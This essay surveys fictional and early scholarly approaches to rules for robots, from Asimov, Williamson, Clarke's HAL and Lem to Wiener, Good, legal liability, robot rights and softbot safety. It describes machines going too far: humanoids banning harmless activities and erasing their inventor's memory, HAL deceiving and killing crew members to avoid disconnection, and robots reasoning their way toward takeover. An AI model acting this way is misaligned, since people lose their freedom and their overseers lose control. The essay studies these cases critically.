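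"—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) starts from a reasonable question and reaches a worse result. If a robot has to obey human beings, should it obey a child, a criminal, or an intelligent man who knows nothing about the matter? The literal answer is yes, which would be dangerous, so two advanced robots, George Nine and George Ten, must judge whose orders deserve more weight. They decide that a robot should obey the person most fit "by mind, character, and knowledge", and that bodily form is irrelevant. Each then concludes that the other robot is the fittest human being it has met. The story ends with the two in storage, waiting for the time when robots will rule and the laws will protect robots first.

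Asimov meant this story as the ultimate test of the laws, and it led him back to the robot revolt he had invented them to avoid. People had asked the Georges to rank human beings by merit, and the ranking gave them a definition of "human" that people could fail to meet, so the Georges could revolt without breaking any law or losing their reason. A fixed definition would have prevented this. The robots in *Robots and Empire* adopt one, counting every member of the species *Homo sapiens* as human, but that brings back the problem of the child and the criminal. It also protects people only if the robots have the authority, or the luck, to choose the right definition before someone supplies a different one.

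### Ruling for humanity's good

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), huge calculating machines run the world's economy under the First Law. Calvin realizes that they now apply it to humanity as a whole. A Machine will do minimal harm to an individual, "and that only to save a greater number". The Machines also make deliberate mistakes, which Clarke interprets as a way to keep people believing that machines are fallible and that humans still have a part to play. Calvin admits that people no longer understand or control the Machines, but she is not troubled, because she trusts the Machines to do good.

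Asimov took another 35 years to make protecting humanity as a whole into a law. In *The Caves of Steel*, Baley reflects bitterly that a robot may not hurt a person unless it can prove that the harm is for the person's own good in the end. Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation changed this to the good of humanity in general, anticipating Asimov's later law. In *Robots and Empire*, two robots, Daneel and Giskard, state the Zeroth Law, so numbered because it ranks above the First. It forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, to allow humanity to come to harm. The other laws apply only where they do not conflict with it.

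The robots have a serious argument for the change. Under the original First Law, a robot must protect the person in front of it, even if that person is about to destroy everybody else, so Giskard can foresee a catastrophe but do nothing to stop it. The old law also doesn't cover cases where a robot can save several people only by hurting one. Asimov's robots had for years settled such cases by comparing the number of people affected, although the law doesn't provide for this.

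The same novel contains arguments against the Zeroth Law. A human roboticist objects that a robot can point to an injured person but not to an injured humanity. The robots answer that the telepathic Giskard can sense the mental activity of whole populations, but this would be little help to a robot without telepathy. The robots also recognize that the First Law deals with particular people and fairly definite injuries, while the Zeroth Law deals with vague groups and probabilities. To act on the Zeroth Law, a robot has to accept certain harm now for an uncertain benefit that may take centuries to appear. Giskard does this once, and its doubt about whether it was right destroys its brain. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel, now thousands of years old, concedes that in practice "we could never decide".

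Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) calls the Zeroth Law "essentially a doomsday clause" because it lets robots excuse local atrocities in the name of a greater good. The law's wording does allow this. The description is less fair to the robot Giskard, whose doubts are strong enough to kill it. But those doubts come from Giskard's brain, not from the law, so a more confident robot could follow the law without them.

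Most of the harm in the late novels is subtler. Giskard manipulates people's minds to protect them, and makes those who find out forget, because knowing would distress them. Robots solve so many problems that the societies around them stop changing. Clarke observes that Asimov still ends up with a robot takeover, which differs from earlier ones only in needing no force. It is close to Butler's 1863 prediction, in which people live like well-kept animals.

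### A proposal or a device for plots?

Asimov said different things about whether he meant the laws seriously. In 1981 he wrote that when people asked whether the laws would actually govern robots one day, his answer was yes, because they are the only way for rational human beings to deal with robots "or with anything else". He added, sadly, that human beings are not always rational. As a writer, however, he was grateful that the laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying him with conflicts, and relieved that he could always find a new angle in their 61 words.

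Much of the evidence favours the second view. The strength of the laws changes with the needs of the plot. Speedy's Third Law is strong enough to counteract an order, while other robots go to their destruction without complaint. Engineers can edit the First Law in a 1947 story, but a few years later it is inseparable from the brain. In "Sally" (1953), cars with positronic brains kill people and the law never comes up. An engineer proposing a safety system would have tried to remove these inconsistencies, but Asimov had little reason to.

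The laws also omit almost everything a builder would need. Clarke tried to write down the extra rules that the stories take for granted. These include requirements that a robot act only when the laws govern its actions, do the job it was made for, and not help build robots without the laws. He adds rules about whom robots should obey and protect when some robots supervise others. The result is longer and harder to apply than the original three laws, and Clarke still doesn't think it would always produce the right behaviour. He expects that a real attempt would end in "fuzzy generalities" because it would have to satisfy many different interests.

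The science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer objects to the laws as a proposal for different reasons. In *On Laws of Robotics* he argues that military funders pay for machines so that they can harm the people on the other side. He adds that robots constantly take people's jobs, which the First Law would forbid because losing a job is harm. The military objection shows that some buyers would refuse the laws, but not that the laws would fail for those who accepted them. The objection about jobs is more damaging, because if harm includes unemployment, a robot can do hardly any useful work, and if it does not, somebody has to decide what counts as harm. Herbie had the same difficulty because it counted hurt feelings as harm.

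Clarke goes further and claims that Asimov's stories, taken together, "disprove the contention that he began with". He thinks they show that no set of rules can reliably control robots, but fiction cannot establish that. Asimov chose cases in which the laws fail because a story needs something to go wrong, so one cannot infer from the stories how often such failures would happen. Some of the failures also depend on his inventions, such as positronic potentials and mind reading, which there is no reason to expect in a real robot. An engineer who disliked Speedy's weights could use strict priority instead, but then anyone could order the robot to destroy itself.

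Other failures could happen without any invented science. The poisoned milk case requires only two machines that each have part of the information, and a simple machine is easier to use in this way than one of Asimov's. The Solarian case requires only that someone else decides who counts as human. In both cases a robot could follow the First Law perfectly and still kill, so making it more obedient would not solve the problem.

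## What problems did other writers find in rules for robots?

Asimov wrote mostly about the wording of his laws and what a robot knows when it applies them. He paid less attention to who writes the rules, since a single company with well-meaning engineers makes the robots in most of his early stories. Roger Clarke observes that later science fiction mostly accepts Asimov's laws, openly or tacitly. But several writers gave their machines other rules and found other faults in them.

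### Protection without limit

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", small black robots called humanoids spread from planet to planet to look after people. The story appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, whose editor, Campbell, had worked on the Three Laws with Asimov. One great brain, the Central, controls every humanoid and has a single rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm".

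Sledge, who invented the humanoids, had good reasons for the rule. He had discovered a new physical force, and armies had used it to make weapons that devastated his planet. Even among the ruins, some politicians and military adventurers wanted robots they could use to loot other worlds. So he built the Central in hiding and designed it to protect the directive from any human interference.

The humanoids take over without a fight. In the town of Two Rivers they ask Underhill, who sells ordinary household androids, to sign his property over to them in return for their service. When he refuses, they offer every home a free trial. His customers want refunds, and his bank stops lending to him. A humanoid helping the police then catches him running a red light and says driving is too dangerous for people. It tells him not to fear the humanoids, because they cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent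 greater injury to another".

At home, the humanoids take away Underhill's wife's kitchen knives and needles, then her sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life. They remove her novels because the characters are unhappy and in danger. Underhill cannot turn on his own bath taps, since he might drown himself. When he sarcastically suggests that the humanoids will let him have wooden blocks to play with, one replies that wood is hard and has splinters, and offers him plastic ones.

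The same reasoning leads to every ban. Somebody deciding whether to cook weighs the value of cooking, *V*, against the probability of an injury, *p*, multiplied by its severity, *h*, and cooks if *V* is greater than *ph*. The Prime Directive has no equivalent of *V*, so the humanoids ban any activity if *ph* is above zero and they can offer something safer. Underhill's wife would lose her kitchen whether one meal in ten thousand ended in a burn or one in ten million.

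The humanoids also aim to make people happy, but this doesn't lead them to lift the bans, because they treat the misery the bans cause with drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery. Some of the damage involves no ban. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because her humanoid teachers play better than she ever will, and a rule that let people take reasonable risks would not give her a reason to practise.

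When Sledge sees the results, he tries to rewrite the directive. He had given himself an exemption that barred humanoids from touching or restricting him unless he asked, but it ranks below the directive, so they drag him away from the controls and exile him. Years later, in a room above Underhill's garage, he builds a weapon to destroy the Central. The humanoids have known about it all along and let him finish because they can use it as a source of power. He collapses, and they refuse to help him until he gives up his exemption. Underhill next sees him in hospital with a bandaged head, cheerful and unable to remember that he invented anything. The humanoids say they have removed a tumour. Underhill, terrified, assures them that he is perfectly happy too.

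The rule's wording is at fault because it sets no limit on protection and gives no weight to what people want to do. Better knowledge would make the humanoids worse, since they already have sharper senses than people and would only find more dangers. Sledge, who wrote the rule, is also at fault because he decided alone what was good for everybody and then made it impossible for anyone to correct him.

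In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) argues that Williamson's directive and Asimov's Three Laws rest on the same basic assumptions, although Asimov's robots improve human life and Williamson's take away people's freedom. Stoddard is right about the wording, since the First Law also overrides an order to be left alone. Asimov touched on overprotection in "Little Lost Robot", but in that story the manufacturer can supply robots with a different law. He largely left aside the question of who may change a rule once robots everywhere are following it. That question has no easy answer, because if Sledge had been able to amend the directive, the looters could have amended it too.

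Stoddard also reads both writers politically, with the robots standing for a planned economy that Asimov welcomed and Williamson feared. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* he adds that Williamson looked at Asimov's helpful robot from another angle rather than going back to the hostile one. Williamson gave a less partisan explanation. In a 1991 interview that the publisher Galaxy Press quotes, he connected the story with the atomic bomb and the feeling that inventions made "with the best intentions" might end in disaster. He also linked the story's emotional force to having been overprotected as a child.

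### Orders that cannot both be obeyed

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It counts as a robot here because it sees through the ship's cameras and controls its doors and equipment. HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be working. The two astronauts who are awake talk about disconnecting it, and HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them, cuts off life support to three more who are in hibernation, and refuses to let the last man, Dave Bowman, back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and shuts HAL down.

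Kubrick leaves HAL's motive open, but Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the script with him, explains it in the novel of the same name. The real purpose of the voyage is to investigate signs of intelligent life, and HAL's superiors on Earth have ordered it to hide this from the two men it talks to every day. But HAL's ordinary work requires it to give the crew accurate information, and it begins to make mistakes under the strain. When the men threaten to disconnect it, HAL takes this for something like death. It also has instructions to continue the mission alone in an emergency.

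Each instruction is clear enough by itself, and HAL understands the situation better than the astronauts do. The people who gave the orders are at fault, because they did not consider what would happen when one machine had to follow them all. In "Runaround", Speedy gets stuck between an order and its own safety, which the Three Laws at least rank. The Laws do not rank two orders from the same authority. A First Law would have stopped HAL from killing anyone, but HAL would still have had to deceive the people who depended on it.

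An obvious remedy, making the machine report any conflict in its orders, might not have saved this crew. In the novel, HAL would have denied that anything was wrong, like a neurotic who cannot see his own symptoms.

### Robots that pass for people

Two Bulgarian writers extended Asimov's list. In the novel *Icarus's Way* (1974), Lyuben Dilov added a fourth law requiring robots to always reveal that they are robots. Designers in the novel had been making robots look as human as possible, and the law ended the misunderstandings this caused.

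Asimov had raised the question in "Evidence" without treating it as a problem that needed a rule. In that story, Stephen Byerley, a politician who may be a robot, refuses to let anyone examine him. He seems to prove that he is human by punching a heckler, which the First Law forbids robots to do. Susan Calvin later points out that the heckler could have been a robot too. She does not mind, because she thinks a robot would make an excellent official. Dilov's law protects the voters' interest in knowing what they are voting for, which Calvin ignores. The original three laws leave this gap because none of them prohibits deception as such. Chinese regulators have since imposed a related duty on some AI services.

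A robot can obey Dilov's law only if it knows it is a robot. In Nikola Kesarovski's story "The Fifth Law" (1983), a humanoid robot that does not know this hugs a man and crushes his chest, unaware of its own strength. Kesarovski's fifth law therefore requires a robot to know that it is a robot.

This time the defect is in the machine's knowledge, and another built-in rule probably cannot repair it. A robot that believes it is human will assume that a law for robots does not apply to it. Its builders have to supply the knowledge, so the fifth law only makes sense as a rule for them. Even a robot that knew it was a robot would also need to know how hard it can squeeze and how much a rib can bear. David Langford joked about the same gap in a science fiction parody, in which nobody had explained the word "injure" to a robot.

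### Rules that serve the people who write them

Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, is set in a future Japan where robots have feelings, go to school, hold jobs and live in families. The law that governs them is more like a civil code than a set of safety rules. Two of its provisions, that robots must serve people and must never injure or kill them, resemble Asimov's laws. Others forbid robots to make money, to leave the country without permission, or to change their faces and become somebody else. Robots must also call the person who made them "father", and they may not rebuild a robot that people have taken apart.

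Parts of this code were close to the lives of Tezuka's Japanese readers, who could not freely travel abroad as tourists until 1964. But the code gives robots duties and hardly any protection in return. The scientist who builds Astro to replace his dead son sells him to a circus when Astro fails to grow, yet the code still treats the scientist as Astro's father. If people destroy a robot, even wrongly, the ban on rebuilding prevents its friends from restoring it.

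The wording is precise and the robots understand it, so any injustice arises because only humans wrote the law. Whether it is unjust depends on the robots' feelings, since a ban on forging money or taking a false identity would be a sensible precaution for machines that feel nothing. In his early stories, Asimov seldom asked what people owe to robots, but he dealt with the question at length in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), where a robot goes to court for its freedom. The 2009 film *Astro Boy* shows a practical difficulty, as an old robot named Zog can ignore the laws because he was built before they were compulsory.

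In Paul Verhoeven's film *RoboCop* (1987), a company executive secretly adds a rule that protects himself. The company runs the Detroit police and rebuilds a murdered officer, Alex Murphy, as an armoured machine that still has part of his brain, so he is a cyborg and not strictly a robot. His three known directives are to serve the public trust, protect the innocent and uphold the law. He discovers a fourth when he tries to arrest the executive, Dick Jones, who is involved in murder, and his body shuts down. The fourth directive prevents him from acting against any senior officer of the company.

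A citizen who read the first three directives would find little to object to, and even RoboCop does not know what the fourth contains until it stops him. The fourth directive works exactly as intended, so clearer wording or a better-informed machine would not help the public. They need someone independent to inspect the whole list. Because the directive is precise, it stops protecting Jones when the head of the company fires him and he is no longer a senior officer. RoboCop then shoots him.

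Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979) had already combined a secret rule with a robot that passes for human. Ash, the science officer of a cargo ship, is an android with company orders to bring back a dangerous creature, even if the crew die. His colleagues do not know about the orders or that he is a machine, so they have no reason to watch him. Dilov's law would have required Ash to reveal that he was a robot, though not his orders.

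More public involvement does not necessarily produce better rules. In *RoboCop 2* (1990), the company consults concerned citizens and then gives RoboCop hundreds of extra directives about good manners and a positive attitude. He becomes useless as a policeman, and recovers only by giving himself an electric shock that erases all his directives, including the original four.

### Can anyone guarantee the rules?

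The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem questioned an assumption behind most of these stories, that engineers can make a robot follow its rules. In *Robots in Science Fiction*, Lem (1970) objected that nobody could technically guarantee laws of the kind Asimov described. If he was right, a robot might break its laws no matter how they were worded, what the robot knew or who wrote them.

There is a strong argument for this view. A simple, fixed device can stop a robot's arm from moving too fast, but it cannot recognise harm. To do that, a robot has to learn about people and apply what it has learned to situations its designers never saw. It may then learn something false, or reason its way to an exception to its rules, as the two Georges do in Asimov's story. Asimov did not have to solve this problem, because he could leave the mathematics of his imaginary positronic brain unexplained.

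The argument counts against claims that a safeguard is certain to work, but not against using safeguards. Nobody can guarantee that a lift cable will hold, so engineers estimate how often cables fail and add a brake. A safeguard that usually works could be worth having in one household robot. It would be much less reassuring in the Central, where a single failure would affect every humanoid at once.

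Lem's fiction gives further reasons to doubt rules for robots. In "How the World Was Saved", an inventor builds a machine that can make anything beginning with the letter N. His rival orders it to make Nothing, and it starts removing things from the universe. The machine obeys perfectly, and the trouble comes from the wording of the order. Another of Lem's machines insists that two and two make seven, and tears itself from its foundations to chase the inventor who corrected it. Zebrowski (2021), in *Artificial instinct*, argues from such stories that anyone who builds a humanlike mind should expect humanlike faults, such as anger at being told one is wrong. This argument applies only to machines that resemble people in the relevant ways, whereas the difficulty of guaranteeing a law about harm affects any machine that has to learn what harm is.

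Even a reliable safeguard would have to be in every robot, including those from manufacturers who did not want it. In a 2005 story that reuses the title "I, Robot", Cory Doctorow imagines that only a police state could enforce this. The state's only licensed company makes robots with the Three Laws, and they are plainly inferior to those from a rival country that does not restrict its engineers.

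Lem's objection also weakens Williamson's warning. If no engineer can guarantee that a robot will keep to a rule, then Sledge could not have made his directive unbreakable, and people might one day have found a way around it. But they also could not have relied on the humanoids not to hurt them. John Sladek's novel *Tik-Tok* (1983) shows how dangerous it can be to assume a safeguard works. Everyone in it believes that "asimov circuits" keep robots harmless. The robot Tik-Tok finds that his do not restrain him, and begins to suspect that no such circuits have ever existed. He commits one murder after another, which is easier because nobody thinks to suspect a robot.

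## What did scientists, lawyers and futurologists add before 2000?

Mathematicians had already been worrying about losing control of real computers for two decades when Lem published his doubts about Asimov's laws in 1970. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted in 1951 that once machines could think at all, they would quickly outstrip "our feeble powers". In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about the subject, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Turing's conclusion that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. Turing mentioned Butler's *Erewhon* as a precedent, but he did not say how machines would take control or what anyone could do about it.

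### Machines that act before anyone can stop them

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine produces only what people put into it, and that its makers can therefore always correct it. His main counterexample was a checkers program that gave weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. Between games, it calculated which weights would have fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

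Wiener accepted that people could in principle understand every move such a machine makes. But they might need so long to do so that their criticism would come after the machine had finished its task. A working way to stop the machine prevents a disaster only if people can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the machine does irreversible damage.

Even a slow machine can do damage before its owner knows to stop it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unwanted bottles because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He could have switched the factory off at any moment, but he had no information that would have led him to do so. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he does not sense his body's position. Similarly,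 the owner of the overgrown golem could have rubbed out the letter on any day before it grew too tall.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it". He worried most about a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation.

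Most of Wiener's other illustrations came from stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's machines had no equivalent of Asimov's First Law to override a careless order, so the wording of the order mattered more.

Wiener's advice is hard to follow because the people who most need it can't list everything they want in advance, and he offered no method for doing so. His reasoning also suggests a second remedy: make the machine slower or its actions reversible. Louis can correct a robot that waits ten minutes before calling his family, but he can't undo a drug injection, so the designers of a robot that gives injections would need a far more exact idea of what he wants.

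Wiener also saw a conflict in wanting a slave to be both intelligent and subservient. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have run the lives of their duller Roman masters, and that the takeover Butler had predicted would come closer as machines improved. He did not mean that machines would resent their position. According to Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), Wiener wrote elsewhere in 1960 that he did not think people would feel any moral responsibility for a machine's welfare.

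### Good and the last invention

The British statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it.

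Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. In one story he had read, a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could improve itself gradually instead, which would remove its reason to refuse.

Good's argument depends on the unstated premise that each new machine will improve on the last by a similar proportion. A machine that designs better than people do can improve on their best work, but later gains may be smaller. If each machine is 10% better than the one before, then after 25 generations the latest is nearly eleven times as good as the first. If the improvement instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Whether there is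 an explosion depends on how quickly design gets harder, which Good could only guess.

Good's proviso about docility is also circular, because people would already need to control the machine to trust its answer about how to control it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, complained in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would no more be humanity's "tool", he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the effects of the idea, because their work required them to imagine what came next.

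Asimov had assumed that a positronic brain would make a robot docile. The mathematicians Good and Wiener had nothing to replace that assumption, and both left open what rule would make a machine docile.

### Who would answer for a robot's actions?

Lawyers and political scientists could avoid this problem by asking what a court should do after a machine had caused harm. Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a political scientist in Israel, was among the first to deal with the question at length, in *Frankenstein unbound* (1981), a paper in the academic futurology journal *Futures*. He proposed four categories of harmful behaviour by intelligent machines, with examples from cybernetics and science fiction, and was especially interested in crimes by humanoids. He then looked for existing law that courts could adapt.

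Harris lists the models that Lehman-Wilzig considered, which range from treating the robot as property to treating it as a person responsible for its own acts. Suppose a household robot breaks a visitor's arm. Under product liability, the visitor would claim against the manufacturer, as she would for a defective ladder. If the law treated robots like dangerous animals, she would claim against the robot's keeper, who ought to have known what it might do. The law of slavery also made the owner pay, but it recognised that the slave had made a choice. Finally, courts could treat the robot like a child or an adult of diminished mental capacity, and hold it responsible only for what it could understand.

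Product liability gives the manufacturer a reason to design a safer arm, while the law on animals gives the owner a reason to keep the robot away from visitors. The judge's task also differs, from examining the machine's design under the first model to deciding what the robot understood under the last, which nobody in 1981 knew how to do.

Lehman-Wilzig thought that the law might gradually treat robots more like people as their intellectual powers approached those of humans, as it had once done with slaves. But he overstated those powers. In a passage that McNally and Inayatullah quote at length in *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century* (1988), he wrote that researchers had already built or proved possible machines that reproduce, repair themselves without limit, and are as creative as humans. Proving that an abstract machine could reproduce is much easier than building a robot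 that does. McNally and Inayatullah also quote a remark that no program of the day could tell a dish from a cup.

Other lawyers drew on machines already in use. Leon Wein, a law professor in Brooklyn, collected disputes over cash machines. In one, a woman sued Citibank over $800 that its computer recorded her withdrawing on two afternoons. Her employer confirmed that she had been at the office both times, and the judge believed her. Wein (1992), in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, also cites a case in which a court said that the bank must adapt its machines to give an account of a transaction, as a human cashier can. He expected judges to dictate the design of automated machines, perhaps more than engineers would.

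Wein argued that the law should treat some unattended machines as legal agents with duties but no rights. One of his examples was the automatic defibrillator, which monitors a heart patient and decides when to give a shock. In his history of liability, early Roman law required a master whose slave injured somebody to hand the slave over, and later masters could pay compensation instead. When free employees replaced slaves, courts still made employers pay for accidents at work, because employers had the money. Wein thought automation was bringing back the older relationship, in which owners pay for damage done by their property.

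This history partly undermines Wein's conclusion. A defibrillator has no money, so an injured patient would gain little from suing it, and the hospital or the manufacturer would still have to pay. He argues more convincingly that a machine and a person doing the same job can lead to different legal results. If a nurse and a defibrillator make the same mistake, it matters to the patient whether a court judges them by the same standard.

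Robert Freitas, a California lawyer, wrote a humorous article for law students called *The Legal Rights of Robots* (1985). He proposed that courts compare a machine with others of its technological generation, as they compare a person with a reasonable person. He found early signs of this in two aviation cases, where courts treated a pilot's decision not to use the autopilot, or to switch it off in a crisis, as possible evidence of negligence. He also pointed out that supermarket computers were already ordering stock from warehouse computers, so machines were forming contracts without anyone reading them.

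Freitas noticed a difficulty that none of Lehman-Wilzig's models covers. Animals, slaves and children each have one mind in one body, but a robot's software can move. If a robot commits a crime while running one program and is running another when the police arrest it, they may have the wrong culprit. Punishing the body would be pointless, and punishing the software might mean finding every copy. A household robot that witnessed a crime could also pass its memories to another robot, which would then testify. Freitas thought courts might accept such evidence only from robots with tamperproof recorders like those in airliners.

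He also found Asimov's laws open to abuse, since the Second Law would let anyone order a robot to steal or to destroy other robots. He suggested that corrupting a robot's laws might one day be a serious crime. Such a law for people would protect the laws built into robots, a task Asimov had mostly left to the manufacturer.

### Rights, and the ridicule they attracted

The question of what people might owe robots predates these papers. In his 1956 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Harold Lasswell asked at what point "super-machines" or "ex-robots" would be entitled to the protection of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *The Political Science of Science* (Lasswell, 1956) dealt with weapons, production and evolution, and the question about machines was a small part of its discussion of evolution.

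Lasswell was mainly concerned that political scientists had been unprepared for the atomic bomb. According to Brunner's encyclopedia entry *Lasswell, Harold D.*, he believed they could have foreseen it from research published before the war, but had no regular procedure for doing so. He wanted them to describe where current policies were leading, work out how that would affect human freedom and dignity, and invent alternatives. Čapek and Asimov had imagined the consequences of inventions without any such procedure, but Lasswell wanted political scientists to do so as part of their job, so that officials would have policies to choose from before an invention arrived.

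Philosophers asked whether a machine could be conscious. Harris describes a test that Michael Scriven proposed in 1960. Engineers would teach a robot English, teach it not to lie, and ask whether it was a person. The first robot to say yes would count as one. But an honest robot could be wrong about itself. Kesarovski's robot sincerely believed it was human, so it would have passed. In 1964 Hilary Putnam predicted that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem much faster than anyone expected. He thought discriminating against a robot for its hard body was as silly as discriminating against a person for their skin colour.

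Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah wrote about robot rights as researchers for Hawaii's courts, which had set up a futures programme as part of their planning. The programme forecast caseloads, studied the effects of proposed laws, and looked for "emerging issues" that decision makers knew little about but that might affect them greatly. McNally and Inayatullah tried to convince readers of a strong possibility that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years.

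McNally and Inayatullah relied more on history than on engineering. They quoted the American lawyer Christopher Stone, who had argued in 1972 that natural objects such as trees should have legal rights. He pointed out that each extension of rights had seemed unthinkable beforehand. McNally and Inayatullah added that Buddhist and Native American traditions do not divide persons from things as sharply as Western law does, so respect for a robot need not depend on its resemblance to a human. But they expected robots to gain rights only if this strengthened the capitalist system, most likely when a crisis had made the law unpredictable.

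The historical pattern is weaker evidence than McNally and Inayatullah supposed. Every successful claim to rights may once have seemed unthinkable, but so did many failed claims, which nobody lists. Slaves and women could also say what had been done to them, whereas McNally and Inayatullah reported the usual view that the robots of their day could not suffer, and relied on future robots being different.

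They wrote that they faced "constant ridicule" and that people in government questioned the credibility of an agency that paid for such work. In *The Rights of Your Robots*, Inayatullah (1998) called the article his most ridiculed. Colleagues in Pakistan mocked him for worrying about robots when they themselves lacked human rights. The futurist Hazel Henderson agreed to join an internet discussion group on condition that nobody brought up the subject.

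The Pakistani objection is serious, because attention to robots may well take attention away from people. Inayatullah replied that the article was meant less as a forecast than as a demonstration that rights come from legal convention, not nature. On this reading, thinking about robots helps people notice who else they deny rights to. But the original article gave a period of 25 to 50 years for its prediction, which makes his defense difficult to sustain.

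### How the early forecasts turned out

Courts and governments can plan around a dated forecast and later check it, which they can't do with a story. The early forecasts about robots and thinking machines had mixed results.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that plays master-level chess | Colleagues of Wiener | 1970–1985 | Achieved in time |
| An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | Good | By 2000 | Not built by then |
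| Computers made from living "biochips" | McNally and Inayatullah | Early 1990s | Silicon remained standard |
| A robot population that may number in the millions | Freitas | About 2000 | Fewer than a million industrial robots, and mostly toys in homes |
| Personal robots that climb stairs, wash dishes and obey spoken English | Freitas | 2005 | Not widely available |
| A low-cost robot option in most new homes | Freitas | 2010 | Did not happen |
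| Legal rights for robots | McNally and Inayatullah | 2013–2038 | Still open |

The chess forecast was the most accurate. Wiener was not a chess expert, so he declined to make a forecast himself and passed on a range of 10 to 25 years from friends who worked on the problem. According to a note in an annotated edition of Wiener, the actual wait was roughly 23 years. His friends were predicting progress on one measurable task by a method they already used.

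Freitas predicted a household robot that could do almost everything. In 2005, the best-known household robot was the Roomba, a wheeled vacuum cleaner that could not climb stairs, wash dishes or understand speech. More than twenty years later, even Stretch 4 mainly reminds its user to do things himself. Freitas did foresee that a household robot would depend on equipment elsewhere in the home. His "homebot" would be the moving part of a system whose computer was in another part of the house, and Stretch 4 relies on sensors around the home.

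Freitas also quoted the sociologist Arthur Harkins, who expected robots with simulated skin to make marriages between people and machines possible within twenty years. The law still did not allow such marriages in 2005. Freitas's own prediction that robots would raise new legal questions was sounder, but the first cases concerned autopilots and cash machines, not humanlike robots.

The forecasters often assumed that a robot would improve evenly until it resembled a human, as robots do in much of fiction. Real machines became excellent at some tasks while remaining helpless at others. A legal scheme that waits for robots to become generally humanlike does not help with the machines that exist before then, so Wein's discussion of cash machines was more useful on this point than Lehman-Wilzig's discussion of humanoids.

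Good's "more probable than not" was at least a claim about probability, which a novelist doesn't need to make. But he gave no figure for how likely the machine was to be docile, although the rest of his argument depended on that. McNally and Inayatullah's "strong possibility" is too vague to translate into a probability.

The institutions lasted better than their predictions. A court that employs people to look for neglected issues can keep looking after one forecast fails, and can compare each year's list with the last. Such work can also bring a strange question to officials' attention, as a British government horizon scan did in 2006 when it raised robot rights again. But the Hawaii programme shows that an agency that depends on public money can lose credibility over a single topic.

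### Asimov's First Law for a computer program

In the 1990s, computer scientists began to examine Asimov's laws as possible specifications. Roger Clarke published his analysis in two parts in *Computer*, a professional magazine, in December 1993 and January 1994. The first part traced the laws through the stories, and the second discussed what people who build information systems should learn from them. Clarke thought that Asimov had uncovered problems that would probably arise in practice. He drafted the longer list of built-in rules, and he also urged his readers to re-examine their professional codes of ethics, which generally did not cover the risks of machines that act by themselves.

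Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to make part of the First Law work. Their 1994 paper "The First Law of Robotics" concerned "softbots", programs that carry out tasks on a computer by planning a series of commands. A softbot has no body, so it is not a robot in the sense used here, but it can do damage. For example, if a user asks it to free disk space, the quickest plan may be to delete her thesis.

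Weld and Etzioni did not attempt a general definition of harm. They let the user state conditions that the program must not disturb, and gave this instruction an exact meaning. Let *w*₀ be the state of the computer at the start and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on its state after each step of the plan. For a condition *C*, the plan is safe if

whenever *C* is true of something in *w*₀, *C* is also true of it in every later state *w*ⱼ.

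Suppose that *C* is "this file is on the disk or has a backup". The thesis is on the disk but has no backup, so *C* is true of it at the start. A plan that only deletes the thesis makes *C* false, so the program has to reject it. A plan that copies the thesis to tape and then deletes it from the disk is safe, because *C* stays true after each step. The reverse order would fail because the thesis would be gone before the program could copy it.

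They added a weaker instruction to restore conditions, which they called tidiness. For example, a program that unpacks a compressed file to read it should pack it again afterwards if it can. Safety comes before the user's goal, and the goal comes before tidiness. If no safe plan exists, the program must not carry out an unsafe one. Asimov wrote the same strict ranking into his laws, then abandoned it for the sake of Speedy's story. The ranking is easier to accept here because the user decides what the program must protect, and a softbot has no expensive body for a passer-by to destroy.

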